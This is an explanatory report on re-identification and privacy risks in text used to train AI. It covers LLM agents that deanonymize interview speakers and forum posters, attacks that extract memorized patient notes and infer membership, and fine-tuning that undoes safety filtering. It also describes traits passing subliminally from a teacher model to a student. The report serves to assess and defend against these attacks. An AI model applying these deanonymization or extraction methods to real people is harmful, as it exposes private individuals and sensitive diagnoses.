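Searching the web for the person behind a text used to be slow. The analysts who attacked the eye-drop trial report spent about 24 hours on each suspected match. A language-model agent, which can run searches, read the results and choose the next search, can do similar work in minutes. It can also use clues that no scrubber has a category for, such as a project the speaker describes or the order of their jobs.

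The tests below mostly use interviews and online posts, which resemble the chat logs that AI companies collect. The results don't apply directly to clinical notes, because public web pages often describe people's work but usually not their illnesses.

### Identifying people from their posts

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site. All had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, account handles and personal links. The agent then searched the web using only this summary. It named the right person for 226 users (67%) and a wrong one for 25, and it gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so an attacker could search for all 500 American participants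 in the eye-drop trial for $2,000 or less, though the trial report would give the agent much less information to work with.

The 67% is probably too high for well-scrubbed text. The researchers deliberately left in institutions, interests and the names of people the user knew, some of which an ordinary scrubber would remove. The users had also linked their accounts to their CVs, so they were not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say these profiles are much easier to identify than most.

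They also tried the agent on real interviews. The AI company Anthropic had published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. The agent searched for 33 scientists who had talked about their past research and proposed names for 11. The researchers judged 9 of these names correct, but no participant confirmed a match. Those 9 make up 27% of the 33 interviews they chose and 7% of the 125 interviews with scientists.

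A larger experiment tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News, without using web search. A model condensed each account into a short profile, a similarity search picked the 100 closest accounts, and stronger models compared them and gave a confidence score. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the answers were right, the attack found 45.1% of the matches. Similarity search alone found 4.4%, and an older method, adapted from a well-known attack on Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

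This attack also worked well on long lists of candidates. When 90% of its answers had to be right, it found 68% of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. A random pick like the one in the New York hospital study would have been about 89 times less likely to succeed on the longer list. A long list is therefore weak protection if the text contains enough detail for a model to compare the candidates.

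People are also easier to identify when more of their text is available. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and tried to match each user across them. Again with 90% of answers right, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A test on single messages or notes will therefore understate the risk to someone whose whole history is in the dataset.

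### AgentDoxx

Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of who took part in its interviews, so outside researchers can't tell how many speakers an attack failed to identify. For *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) therefore created 822 synthetic interviews based on real people. They chose people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. A language model collected facts from those pages and wrote an interview with each person about using AI at work, describing employers and publications without naming them. Two other models and human reviewers then checked for remaining identifiers. When 30 people tried to tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones, they were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

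Wen and Li ran 15 language-model configurations on the interviews. Most of the configurations used web search, and Wen and Li blocked results from the Reddit forum where they had found the people. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's safeguards.

Search only partly explains this success. Without it, three open-weight models still identified 15% to 28% of the speakers from what they had learned in training. Even with search, one of them, Kimi K3, often put the right name in a query before any result had shown it. This happened in 22.4% of all interviews, while in another 19.1% it found the name in the results first. When Wen and Li reran both groups without search, Kimi K3 still identified 81% of the speakers in the first group and 25% in the second.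 Without web access, it would therefore keep about half of its successes. That share would probably be smaller for people who are less publicly known, since a model is less likely to have learned about them.

Once the right name appeared in the search results, the agents identified the speaker 91% of the time, so the main difficulty was finding the right page. The agents were also fairly good at judging their own answers. For the six strongest configurations with search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked as high confidence. Someone trying to identify the speakers in thousands of interviews could therefore discard most of the wrong names without checking them. Wrong names also do harm, because they link a stranger to somebody else's words.

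### What the 85.3% refers to

Wen and Li tested defences on a sample of 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 configurations had already identified the speaker. They used Presidio to mask the remaining named entities, such as places and organizations. At least one attacker still identified the speaker in 122 of the interviews (85.3%). The share of all interviews would be lower, because the sample included only those already found to be identifiable.

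| Interviews | Number tested | Speakers identified |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, best single configuration | 822 | 48.3% |
| Synthetic, at least one configuration | 822 | 61.6% (506) |
| Synthetic, identifiable before masking, at least one attacker after masking | 143 | 85.3% (122) |
| Real, verified matches | 1,250 | 3.4% (43) |

The 85.3% does not generalize to all 506 identifiable interviews, because the sample contains too many that are easy to identify. Kimi K3 identified 97% of the sample before masking but at most about 78% of the 506. The 85.3% may also be too low for the sample itself. Kimi K3 alone matched this combined figure after masking, so either the other 11 attackers identified nobody that it had missed, or the paper reports the best attacker's result as the combined one, in which case the true combined figure should be higher.

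The 3.4% comes from Wen and Li's attack on Anthropic's real interviews. They counted a match as verified if a model named the same person in at least three of four runs, usually with high confidence. A model can make the same mistake three times, so some of the 43 matches may be wrong. But nearly all the runs used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and a stronger attacker might find more people.

Differences between the speakers probably explain much of the gap between 48% and 3.4%. The synthetic interviews describe people who had publicized themselves, including 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers and 101 company heads or founders, and the model that wrote them was told to include as many facts as would sound natural. A typical office worker has a smaller online presence and reveals less in an interview. The 3.4% figure is the more relevant starting point for a company releasing ordinary users' conversations,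 but it applies only to text with some identifying details already removed.

### Masking, paraphrasing and false details

Wen and Li tried several other edits on the same 143 interviews. The table shows how often the 12 attackers named the right person.

| Edit | Characters changed | Average attacker | Best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask named entities | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
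| Mask, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Replace facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Remove passages flagged by a trained model | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |

Masking helped so little because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a number of years. The trained model in the last row learned from records of earlier attacks, including the agents' searches, to find such phrases. It removed about six times as much text as masking and reduced the average success rate by about three times as much.

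False details worked about as well with fewer changes, but several attackers noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors. False details are also a poor choice for training data because the model would be trained on false statements. Telling the agent not to identify anyone lowered the average to 21.6%, but that can't protect released text because attackers write their own instructions.

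### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

A more ambitious defence builds an attacker into the scrubber. *GRASP* (2026) describes the standard version, in which two language models take turns. The first infers private facts about the person from the text, and the second rewrites whatever revealed them. This repeats until the first model can infer nothing more or the rounds reach a set limit. In Marian Kowalczyk's note, the attacker might infer that she is a vet, so the rewriter would change "large-animal vet" to "works outdoors". In the next round, the attacker might infer her sex from "hysterectomy", and the rewriter would change it to "abdominal surgery", which hides her sex but also removes a fact that a doctor might need.

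The method works best with a strong model, which usually means sending the raw text to an outside company. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, tried it with small local models and found that the rewriting destroyed much of the content. The small attacker model kept making guesses that the text did not support, and the rewriter kept deleting harmless text in response. They added a third step that checks whether the text supports each guess before the rewriter changes anything.

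*GuardianAgent* (2026) has a simpler check, which compares the words of each guess with the words of the original text. The paper treats this check as a way to avoid needless edits and does not rely on it to stop inferences from context, because it can reject a correct guess. For example, it would reject the guess that Marian is female because the word "female" does not appear in her note.

These rewriters defend against an attacker that only reads the text. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, May 2026) tested rewritten text against agents that also search the web. It used 53 of Anthropic's real interviews. An earlier attack had linked each one to a particular person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. The paper's own system, AURA, first has a search agent try to identify the speaker. A model then turns the clues that helped into extra categories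 to hide, such as research area or software. The rewriting loop finds the passages that reveal any of these categories. Another model drafts four sets of replacements for those passages, leaving the rest unchanged, and the system picks the set that reveals least.

The three middle columns of the table show how many of the 53 speakers each agent identified after each kind of edit. The last column measures how much useful content survived.

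| Method | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, short prompt | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, detailed prompt | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| Earlier attacker-and-rewriter loop | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard categories | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
| AURA, with extra categories (GPT-4.1) | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |
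| AURA, with extra categories (Qwen3.5-35B) | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

With only the eight standard categories, AURA protected people about as well as the earlier loop. Most of the privacy gain came from adding the categories that the search agent had exposed. A hospital or company could therefore learn a lot by attacking a sample of its own text before scrubbing it, whichever rewriter it uses.

To measure how much content scrubbing preserved, Li and colleagues paired each fact about the speaker with each fact about how that speaker used AI, and counted a pair as kept only if both facts remained. The best version of AURA kept 97.5% of the facts about AI use but only 75% of the facts about the speakers. That loss may be acceptable in a study of attitudes to AI, but in a medical record, facts about the person, such as a job that exposes them to dust, may be part of the diagnosis.

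Rewriting can also introduce errors. Human judges found false information in 13% of the passages from AURA, 19% of those from the earlier loop and 50% of those from the short prompt, though the last two figures come from only 16 passages each. Even AURA's error rate would be hard to accept in a clinical dataset.

The privacy figures are uncertain as well. With 53 interviews, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.7%, and a result of seven with anything from 5.5% to 25%. All three attackers are also older than the best models available now. In the AgentDoxx sample, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) used search to identify 42% of the speakers before any masking, while GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. Future agents may be able to identify people in text that this year's agents cannot, and nobody can withdraw a dataset once it is public.

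### Scoring attribute inference

An attacker who can't name a person may still learn something private about them. Tests of attribute inference usually have a model guess some or all of the eight attributes that *GraphProfiler* (2026) lists: age, sex, education, income, occupation, current location, place of birth and relationship status. The score is the share of correct guesses. A close answer often counts as correct, such as the right region when the test doesn't require a town.

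The share of correct guesses can be misleading by itself. If 70% of a clinic's patients are women, an attacker who always answers "female" will be right 70% of the time without reading any notes. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if it beats a baseline that never sees the protected data, by more than chance would explain.

Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, an audit from November, build this baseline into a score. Let π be the probability that the attacker gives the true answer before reading the text, and p the probability after reading it. The text has raised the attacker's confidence by p − π. The most it could have raised it is 1 − π, which would make the attacker certain. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the possible gain that the text provided:

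d = (p − π) ÷ (1 − π), with any negative result set to 0

If the attacker starts with a probability of 0.5 for a patient's sex and the text raises it to 0.9, the score is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. A text that doesn't change the probability, such as a blank page, scores 0.

The flaw is in the last step, which changes negative scores to 0. Suppose an edit lowers the probability that the attacker gives the true answer to 0.1. The formula gives −0.8, so the score becomes 0, as if the text revealed nothing. But there are only two answers, so the attacker now gives 0.9 to the wrong one. Anyone who knows that the edit reverses the patient's sex can swap the two probabilities, and the same text then scores 0.8.

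### An edit that only looks private

Duong and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They took 1,249 short patient descriptions from medical exam questions and swapped the words that revealed sex for their opposites, so "she" became "he" and "husband" became "wife". Another version had redaction marks in exactly the same places. The swapped version had the best privacy score of the eight they compared, even though it misled the attacker about the sex of 74% of the patients instead of removing the information.

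They then told the attacker about the swap and asked again. The average probability it gave to the true sex rose from 0.252 to 0.769, and the average privacy score rose from 0.240 to 0.654, where higher means more leakage. The text was the same both times. (The first average score is above zero because some patients' sex was still evident and the negative results of the others could not offset this.)

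Counting correct guesses has the same weakness. The attacker was right about 26% of the patients after the swap and 68% after redaction, which makes the swap look far safer. The problem is visible in AUC, the ranking measure from the New York hospital study, when measured as distance from 50 in either direction. The swap's AUC was 18, which is as informative as 82, and by this measure the swap came sixth of the eight.

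The swap is an artificial example, and the attacker was GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. The result was also less clear on court judgments, where the swap ranked fourth by the same score but still first by the number of correct guesses. Random replacement would be harder to undo because there would be no fixed rule for an attacker to reverse. It would still put false statements in the text, and other clues might expose them, as the hysterectomy would if Marian's note called her "he".

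Pooling results across people can also hide a leak, as it did with the court judgments. The attacker's AUC for sex was 98 for the first person named in each judgment but 32 for the others, because it tended to answer about the first person even when asked about someone else. The AUC for both groups together was 53, which looks like near-perfect privacy. The same could happen in a test on notes that mention a patient, a spouse and a doctor.

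### What a test report should include

**Results for several attackers.** Duong and colleagues compared pairs of edits to see which leaked less. Changing the attacking model changed their verdict in 124 of 504 comparisons. Only five of these changes reversed which edit leaked less, and the rest affected only whether the difference was clear. A report should therefore give each attacker's result, include at least one attacker that can search, and state how many people were identified by at least one attacker. In the AgentDoxx sample with false details, the best attacker identified 57% of the speakers, but 69% were identified by at least one of the 12. The report should also describe how the testers chose the texts, because the identification rate among people already known to be identifiable does not measure the rate among everyone.

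To set a baseline, the tester should ask the attacker the same questions without the document, giving it only what an outsider would know, such as which clinic the notes came from. The report should show results below this baseline as negative instead of zero, and count confident wrong answers separately from cases where the attacker learned nothing.

The simplest test for reversible edits is to describe the editing rule to the attacker and run the attack again. In the November audit, this made the attacker less successful on every edited version of the patient descriptions except the swapped one, so a large rise in success is a clear warning that an edit is reversible. Some rules are hard to describe, especially if a language model did the editing. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) uses an attacker who applies the same process to other texts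 with known answers, then trains on the results. A hospital that uses a publicly available scrubber should assume that an attacker can do this too. If either attacker recovers the attribute, the hospital should treat it as still present in the text.

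## Testing the model trained on the filtered data

The attackers considered so far could read the scrubbed text. If a hospital releases only a model trained on that text, an attacker can query the model but cannot read the notes. The text's leak rate is a poor guide to what this attacker can learn, so the dataset and the model need separate tests. A model may never reproduce a surname that the scrubber missed once, but may readily reproduce one that appears in forty copies of the same paragraph. It can also pick up abilities or habits from text that contains nothing a filter would remove.

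### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorized a passage if it retains the passage closely enough to reproduce it. Extraction is getting the model to output memorized text by querying it. An extraction test covers only the prompts the tester thought of, so its result is a minimum for how much the model has memorized. Membership inference reveals less, because the attacker already holds all or part of somebody's record and learns only whether it was in the training data.

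*Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* describes a common extraction attack. The attacker generates a large amount of text with the model, then measures how predictable each passage is to that model and to a reference model. A passage that is far more predictable to the first model probably comes from its training data. The review adds that models memorize rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common ones. This happens even without overfitting, which is fitting the training data so closely that performance on new data suffers.

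Scrubbers also tend to miss rare names, so the identifiers left in the file are often the kind that a model memorizes best. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, point out that clinicians often copy text from one note into the next, and that models are more likely to memorize duplicated text. If a scrubber misses every copy of one patient's name, fewer patients are exposed than if the same number of misses were spread across many patients, but the model is more likely to learn that name.

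Testers often score membership inference by the share of training records an attack correctly identifies while wrongly flagging very few other records, say one in a thousand. According to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025), this score also limits how well other attacks can do. An attacker who could reconstruct a patient's record from the model could also tell that the record had been in the training data, so if even the best possible attacker cannot infer membership, reconstruction should fail too. The reverse does not hold, because an attacker may be sure that a record was used without being able to extract any of its text.

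### Membership inference on medical models

The most detailed evidence on individual patients comes from *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, Nature, June 2026). The team attacked diagnostic models trained on seven datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of skin images, eye images, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency department records (tables of 64 clinical features). None of the datasets was free text, and the team did not test scrubbing. But the attack uses the images or measurements themselves, so removing names would not stop it.

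The attack works because a model is usually slightly more confident about data it saw in training. Knolle described it to Physics World as essentially a statistical test for telling two models apart. For each dataset, the team trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so about 100 had seen any given record and 100 had not. They then compared the two groups' confidence about that record:

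AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of confidence (on a log-odds scale) for models trained on the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities for models not trained on it. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 2 and both standard deviations are 1, the AUC is Φ(1.41), or 92 on the scale used earlier, where guessing gives 50. A patient's score is the highest score among their records, since identifying one record as training data is enough to show that the patient's data was used.

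The attack did little better than guessing when pooled over all records, but in every dataset it worked almost perfectly for a small number of patients. So few patients barely change the average. If one patient in a thousand had an AUC of 99 and everyone else had 50, the mean would be 50.05.

Larger models exposed more people. On the skin images, the attack did not reach an AUC of 95 or higher for any patient with the smallest model tested. It did so for one in 10,000 patients with a larger model, one in 1,000 with a third and one in ten with a fourth. The fourth model was also much better at diagnosis. The dataset has no patient identifiers, so the team treated each image as a separate patient. The trend was similar for one of the chest X-ray datasets, though the attack was generally less successful there.

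Small groups were often overrepresented among the most vulnerable 1% of records. In the emergency data, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared there 126% more often than their share of the dataset would predict. The excess was 31% for Black patients and 18% for patients with cancer. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, although the models had learned only to predict breast density. Group size explains part of this pattern, but it correlated only weakly to moderately with risk.

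"Near-perfect" here means near-certainty that a known record was in the training data, not that the attacker could name an unknown patient. The audit also had an advantage over a real attacker, because it drew on the behavior of about 100 models trained with each record and 100 trained without it. In a more realistic test, the team attacked two public chest X-ray models using a single ready-made reference model, and the AUCs were 61 and 65. The members and non-members in that test came from different hospitals, so some of the success may come from recognizing the hospital, though real attackers could exploit such differences too.

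An attacker may not need the whole record. Some emergency patients still had high scores when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) argues that research on membership inference exaggerates the danger. It says a real privacy threat requires an unequivocal inference, which these attacks rarely provide, and that the attacks are much weaker against models that perform well on new data. This fits the pooled results in the Nature study but not the results for the most exposed patients, who were at risk even though Knolle and colleagues had taken explicit steps to prevent overfitting.

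Membership matters most when belonging to the training group reveals something about a person, as with the liver clinic. Knolle and colleagues cite a real case, a model that predicts responses to cancer immunotherapy. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a stricter criterion than the success rate. A model passes only if no prompt that reveals membership also uniquely identifies an individual. If a prompt about a large-animal vet in Vermont with triplets and Wilson disease revealed membership, the model would fail, even though the prompt contains no name.

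### Extracting patients' details from language models

To test extraction on clinical text, Ronaghi and colleagues further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of small US family practices. The notes were identifiable, so the results show what can happen without scrubbing. The team included only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, such as depression or HIV, to measure the risk where disclosure would do the most harm.

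The team then prompted the model as attackers with different amounts of knowledge might. An attacker who knew only public facts, such as a patient's age, occupation and number of children, got almost no verbatim text, and the model revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. A better-informed attacker knew details that might appear in an appointment reminder: the patient's name and birth date, the date of the latest visit, the doctor's name and the location of the practice. When the prompt included these details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained verbatim training text, drawn on average from 2.81 of the patient's notes.

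Not all of that text was private, since 36% of the words and word fragments that matched the patient's notes came from templates, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have. The team therefore also measured whether the generated notes disclosed a diagnosis in any wording. The AUC was 91 for abortion and 82 for HIV. To check that the model was not relying only on age and sex, they compared these patients with similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. A hospital could use the same comparison to test a model trained on scrubbed notes.

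Scrubbing under Safe Harbor would remove most of the details in the successful prompt, so those details would no longer lead to the patient's notes. If scrubbing missed a name, the name could still lead to the note it appears in. Ronaghi and colleagues did not train a second model on scrubbed notes, so how far the 95.9% would fall is unknown. They tried to imitate a model trained on redacted text by leaving the name out of prompts, but their model had still seen the names in training.

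*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) tested scrubbing as a defence and reports a trade-off between privacy and usefulness. The scrubber detected email addresses fairly easily but left nearly half of the location mentions in the text. It also masked some medication quantities as birth dates. Locations were a weak category on the SHIELD benchmark too. A model trained on such data can still learn where people live, and it can miss some of the dosage information it needs to learn medicine.

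Scrubbing also fails to protect shared texts if the developer trains a model on the originals. *R.R* (2025) describes an attacker who holds masked texts and can query a model fine-tuned on the unmasked versions. The attacker repeatedly prompts the model to suggest what each mask replaced, then ranks the suggestions and keeps the best. A hospital could be exposed to this attack if it shares scrubbed notes with researchers but trains its own model on the originals.

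The hospital could measure the risk for its own scrubber and model by planting identifiers. In a trial training run, it could add invented patients with the kinds of names its scrubber tends to miss, some appearing once and others twenty times, and then prompt the model for each one. As with annotators, the result would apply only to names like the planted ones. It would also apply only to prompts like those used in the test.

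### What differential privacy adds and costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. During training, the software caps each record's contribution to every update and adds random noise. The guarantee compares a dataset D that contains a given record with a dataset D′ that lacks it. For any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

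A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is negligible, a membership attack can correctly flag members at most e^ε times as often as it wrongly flags outsiders. With ε at 1, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of outsiders can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of members. With ε at 5, the factor is about 148, and the guarantee hardly limits such an attack.

This protection does not depend on the scrubber's recall, so it covers missed names, rare diseases and anything else that appears in only one record. It weakens when information is repeated across records. If ε is 1 for each record and a patient has ten records, the worst-case factor for the patient is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In the Nature study, stronger privacy settings reduced the attack's success, but at ε = 1 some patients' scores exceeded the limit implied for a single record. Knolle and colleagues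 therefore recommend applying the guarantee to whole patients, which generally requires more noise for the same ε. Even then, a clinic's telephone number that appears in hundreds of patients' letters would have little protection. The guarantee covers only the model, so anyone who obtains the training file can still read everything the scrubber missed.

Researchers disagree about how much differential privacy reduces a model's usefulness. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* cites earlier work in which models became substantially less useful at the privacy levels needed to protect personal details. Knolle and colleagues are more optimistic and cite four papers as evidence that strong privacy guarantees need not reduce accuracy much. Three of the four concern images, so they are weaker evidence about clinical text. Knolle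 and colleagues also accept that some loss is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases, because a model has to learn from unusual records to do well on unusual patients. Differential privacy limits the influence of those records most.

An easier option is to check the model's answers for personal details before users see them. This leaves the memorized text in the model, and it gives no protection once other people can download the model and run it without the check.

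### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

AI developers also filter training data to keep models from learning to do dangerous things, such as making biological weapons. This matters most for open-weight models because users can retrain them, and a few hundred steps of further training can undo most safeguards added after the main training run. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never learned the material would be harder to misuse. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Training had a main phase of 500 billion tokens and a final phase of 50 billion with more scientific text.

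The filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from biology papers experts considered relevant to biological threats. It flagged any document containing at least two of them, about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase. The "strong" version removed every flagged document. The "weak" version did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents and put about half of them back. Filtering would have increased the total computation by less than 1% even if the classifier had been used in both phases.

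On two test sets, the list had a recall of 98.0% and 98.2%, with precision of 58% and 44%. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that it probably removed the vast majority of relevant documents. The evidence supports this for scientific papers and for the lectures, exams and articles that a model had rewritten from them, but it is much weaker for ordinary web pages. The web documents added in the second test set all came from those the list had already flagged, so none could count as misses. Both recall figures imply the same number of misses, about 194, all among the papers and their rewrites. A web page that describes the same science in everyday words could pass the filter and never be tested.

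The team measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many could be answered without knowing the biology, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore also reported results for 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the answers alone.

| Training data | All questions | Harder-to-guess questions |
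|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% |

The difference between the two filters on the harder-to-guess questions is well within the margin of error. The filtered models scored close to chance when they had to judge each answer separately instead of comparing the options. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

They then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best existing safeguards. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly disabled a competing method that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics.

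O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms and suggest that good training data may be harder for an attacker to obtain. Filtering also failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The filtered models answered questions about a paper well when given its abstract, so a model that can search the web may be able to look up what was filtered out. Adding the scrambling method helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplying the missing information in the prompt.

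### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with hacking skills and got a much smaller effect. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the company removed cyberattack material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It kept general coding tasks.

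Moonshot tested the model on exploiting recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The unfiltered version therefore gained 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3, and the filter prevented only 9.5 points of that gain, or about a sixth.

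The result may differ from that of *Deep Ignorance* for several reasons. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with more training, so it started with K3's existing knowledge, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Finally, the test supplies some of the missing knowledge by giving the model the program's source code and a short hint (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This makes the task more like answering questions with the abstract in the prompt than answering from memory.

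The filter may also have missed a lot of relevant material. As Maier notes, Moonshot's announcement gives no information about the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model's hacking skills come from text the filter missed or whether it would have learned them anyway. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing an open model that extends the limits of what AI can do in hacking. By its own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored higher, at 85.7%. The released model still solves four out of five tasks, so the filter did not make it weak at hacking.

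### Traits that pass through clean data

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge than for tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up without learning any particular fact. A model can even pick up a tendency from data that never explicitly mentions it, as Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes their experiments, in which they instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes showed a fondness for cats too.

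A filter that removed every reference to cats would have found none in the numbers, so its recall cannot show whether the student picked up the teacher's obsession. Finding out requires testing the student, ideally alongside a second student trained on numbers from a teacher without the obsession.

The main condition for the effect is that teacher and student share a base model, meaning both started from the same trained weights. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect between models with different bases. The effect also seems to depend on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes them, so the LoRA explanation is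 hard to check in those models.

This matters for sanitization when a language model rewrites the text. If a hospital has a model rewrite its notes and then trains another model with the same base on the result, the trained model could pick up some of the rewriting model's traits. Using a different base model for rewriting, or having the scrubber return only a list of identifiers, should largely avoid this. The experiments involved traits such as a favorite animal and are not evidence that a patient's details could pass through number sequences.

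### How much weight recall and model tests deserve

Recall was high for the biology filter and unreported for the hacking filter, and measuring it could not have revealed the cat trait. Recall matters much more for names, because a scrubber that misses twice as many patients' names exposes roughly twice as many people to anyone who reads the file. A good result from testing the trained model does not remove that risk, because the file may get out or another attacker may find a better prompt.

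A missed document about dangerous biology usually harms nobody by itself, especially if it was already public. It matters mainly because of what it helps the model do, which is hard to predict from the number of misses. Ten thousand missed pages might teach the model very little, while one clear explanation could supply a step it lacked. Halving the misses might also change nothing if the remaining pages contain the same facts as the removed ones. The decisive evidence is therefore how well the model performs dangerous biology tasks when testers try hard to get it to succeed, including by training it further and giving it access to search.

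Tests of hacking skill and tests of privacy also need different summaries. An average score is reasonable for hacking skill, because users can apply that skill to many targets. In a privacy test, the average score can be close to chance even when a few patients are almost fully exposed, so the test has to report how exposed the worst-affected patients are and how many there are.

Recall is still useful for a hazardous-knowledge filter because it helps explain why a model trained on the filtered data still does well on a test of that knowledge. If recall is low, a better filter may help. If recall is high on a representative sample and the model still does well, as it might with hacking, the ability probably comes from text or skills that the developer meant to keep, and stricter filtering would start to remove those too.

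## Deciding whether the data can be released

An auditor who has measured the leak rate and run the attacks still needs a limit to compare the results with. Regulators set these limits differently, and the same dataset can meet one limit and fail another.

### What regulators accept

US expert determination requires a "very small" risk but sets no numerical limit, so two competent experts could choose different ones. The expert has to judge each release separately. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *OCR Publishes Guidance for De-Identifying PHI* explains that the same data may carry different risks in different environments, and that the risk in any one environment may change over time. The expert then tests the result and documents the methods and findings, according to the Network for Public Health Law (2020).

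The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada set a risk threshold of 0.09 per patient, which was applied to the eye-drop trial report that Branson and colleagues studied. That is about the chance of picking the right person at random from eleven people who all fit a description. The upper confidence limit of the risk had to meet the threshold, so an uncertain estimate counted against release. But because the threshold is a rate, the number of identifications it allows grows with the dataset. It would allow 45 expected identifications among the trial's 500 American participants and 90,000 among a million patients. The agencies apply the threshold to drug trial reports, and a hospital that uses it for a whole archive accepts far more harm.

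European law has no numerical limit either, but it is stricter about averages. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant for every person in the dataset. An attack can count as successful even if it works on only one person, provided the attacker can be confident enough of the result to treat that person differently. The guidelines propose three criteria:

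- No Record Isolation: no combination of values in the data is unique to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to information about the same person elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can deduce something specific and meaningful about a person from the data.

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If they fail any of them, the organization has to examine whether the failure would let someone identify a person. Clinical notes will nearly always fail the first criterion, because almost no two patients have the same history described in the same words. A hospital releasing free text should therefore expect to need this analysis.

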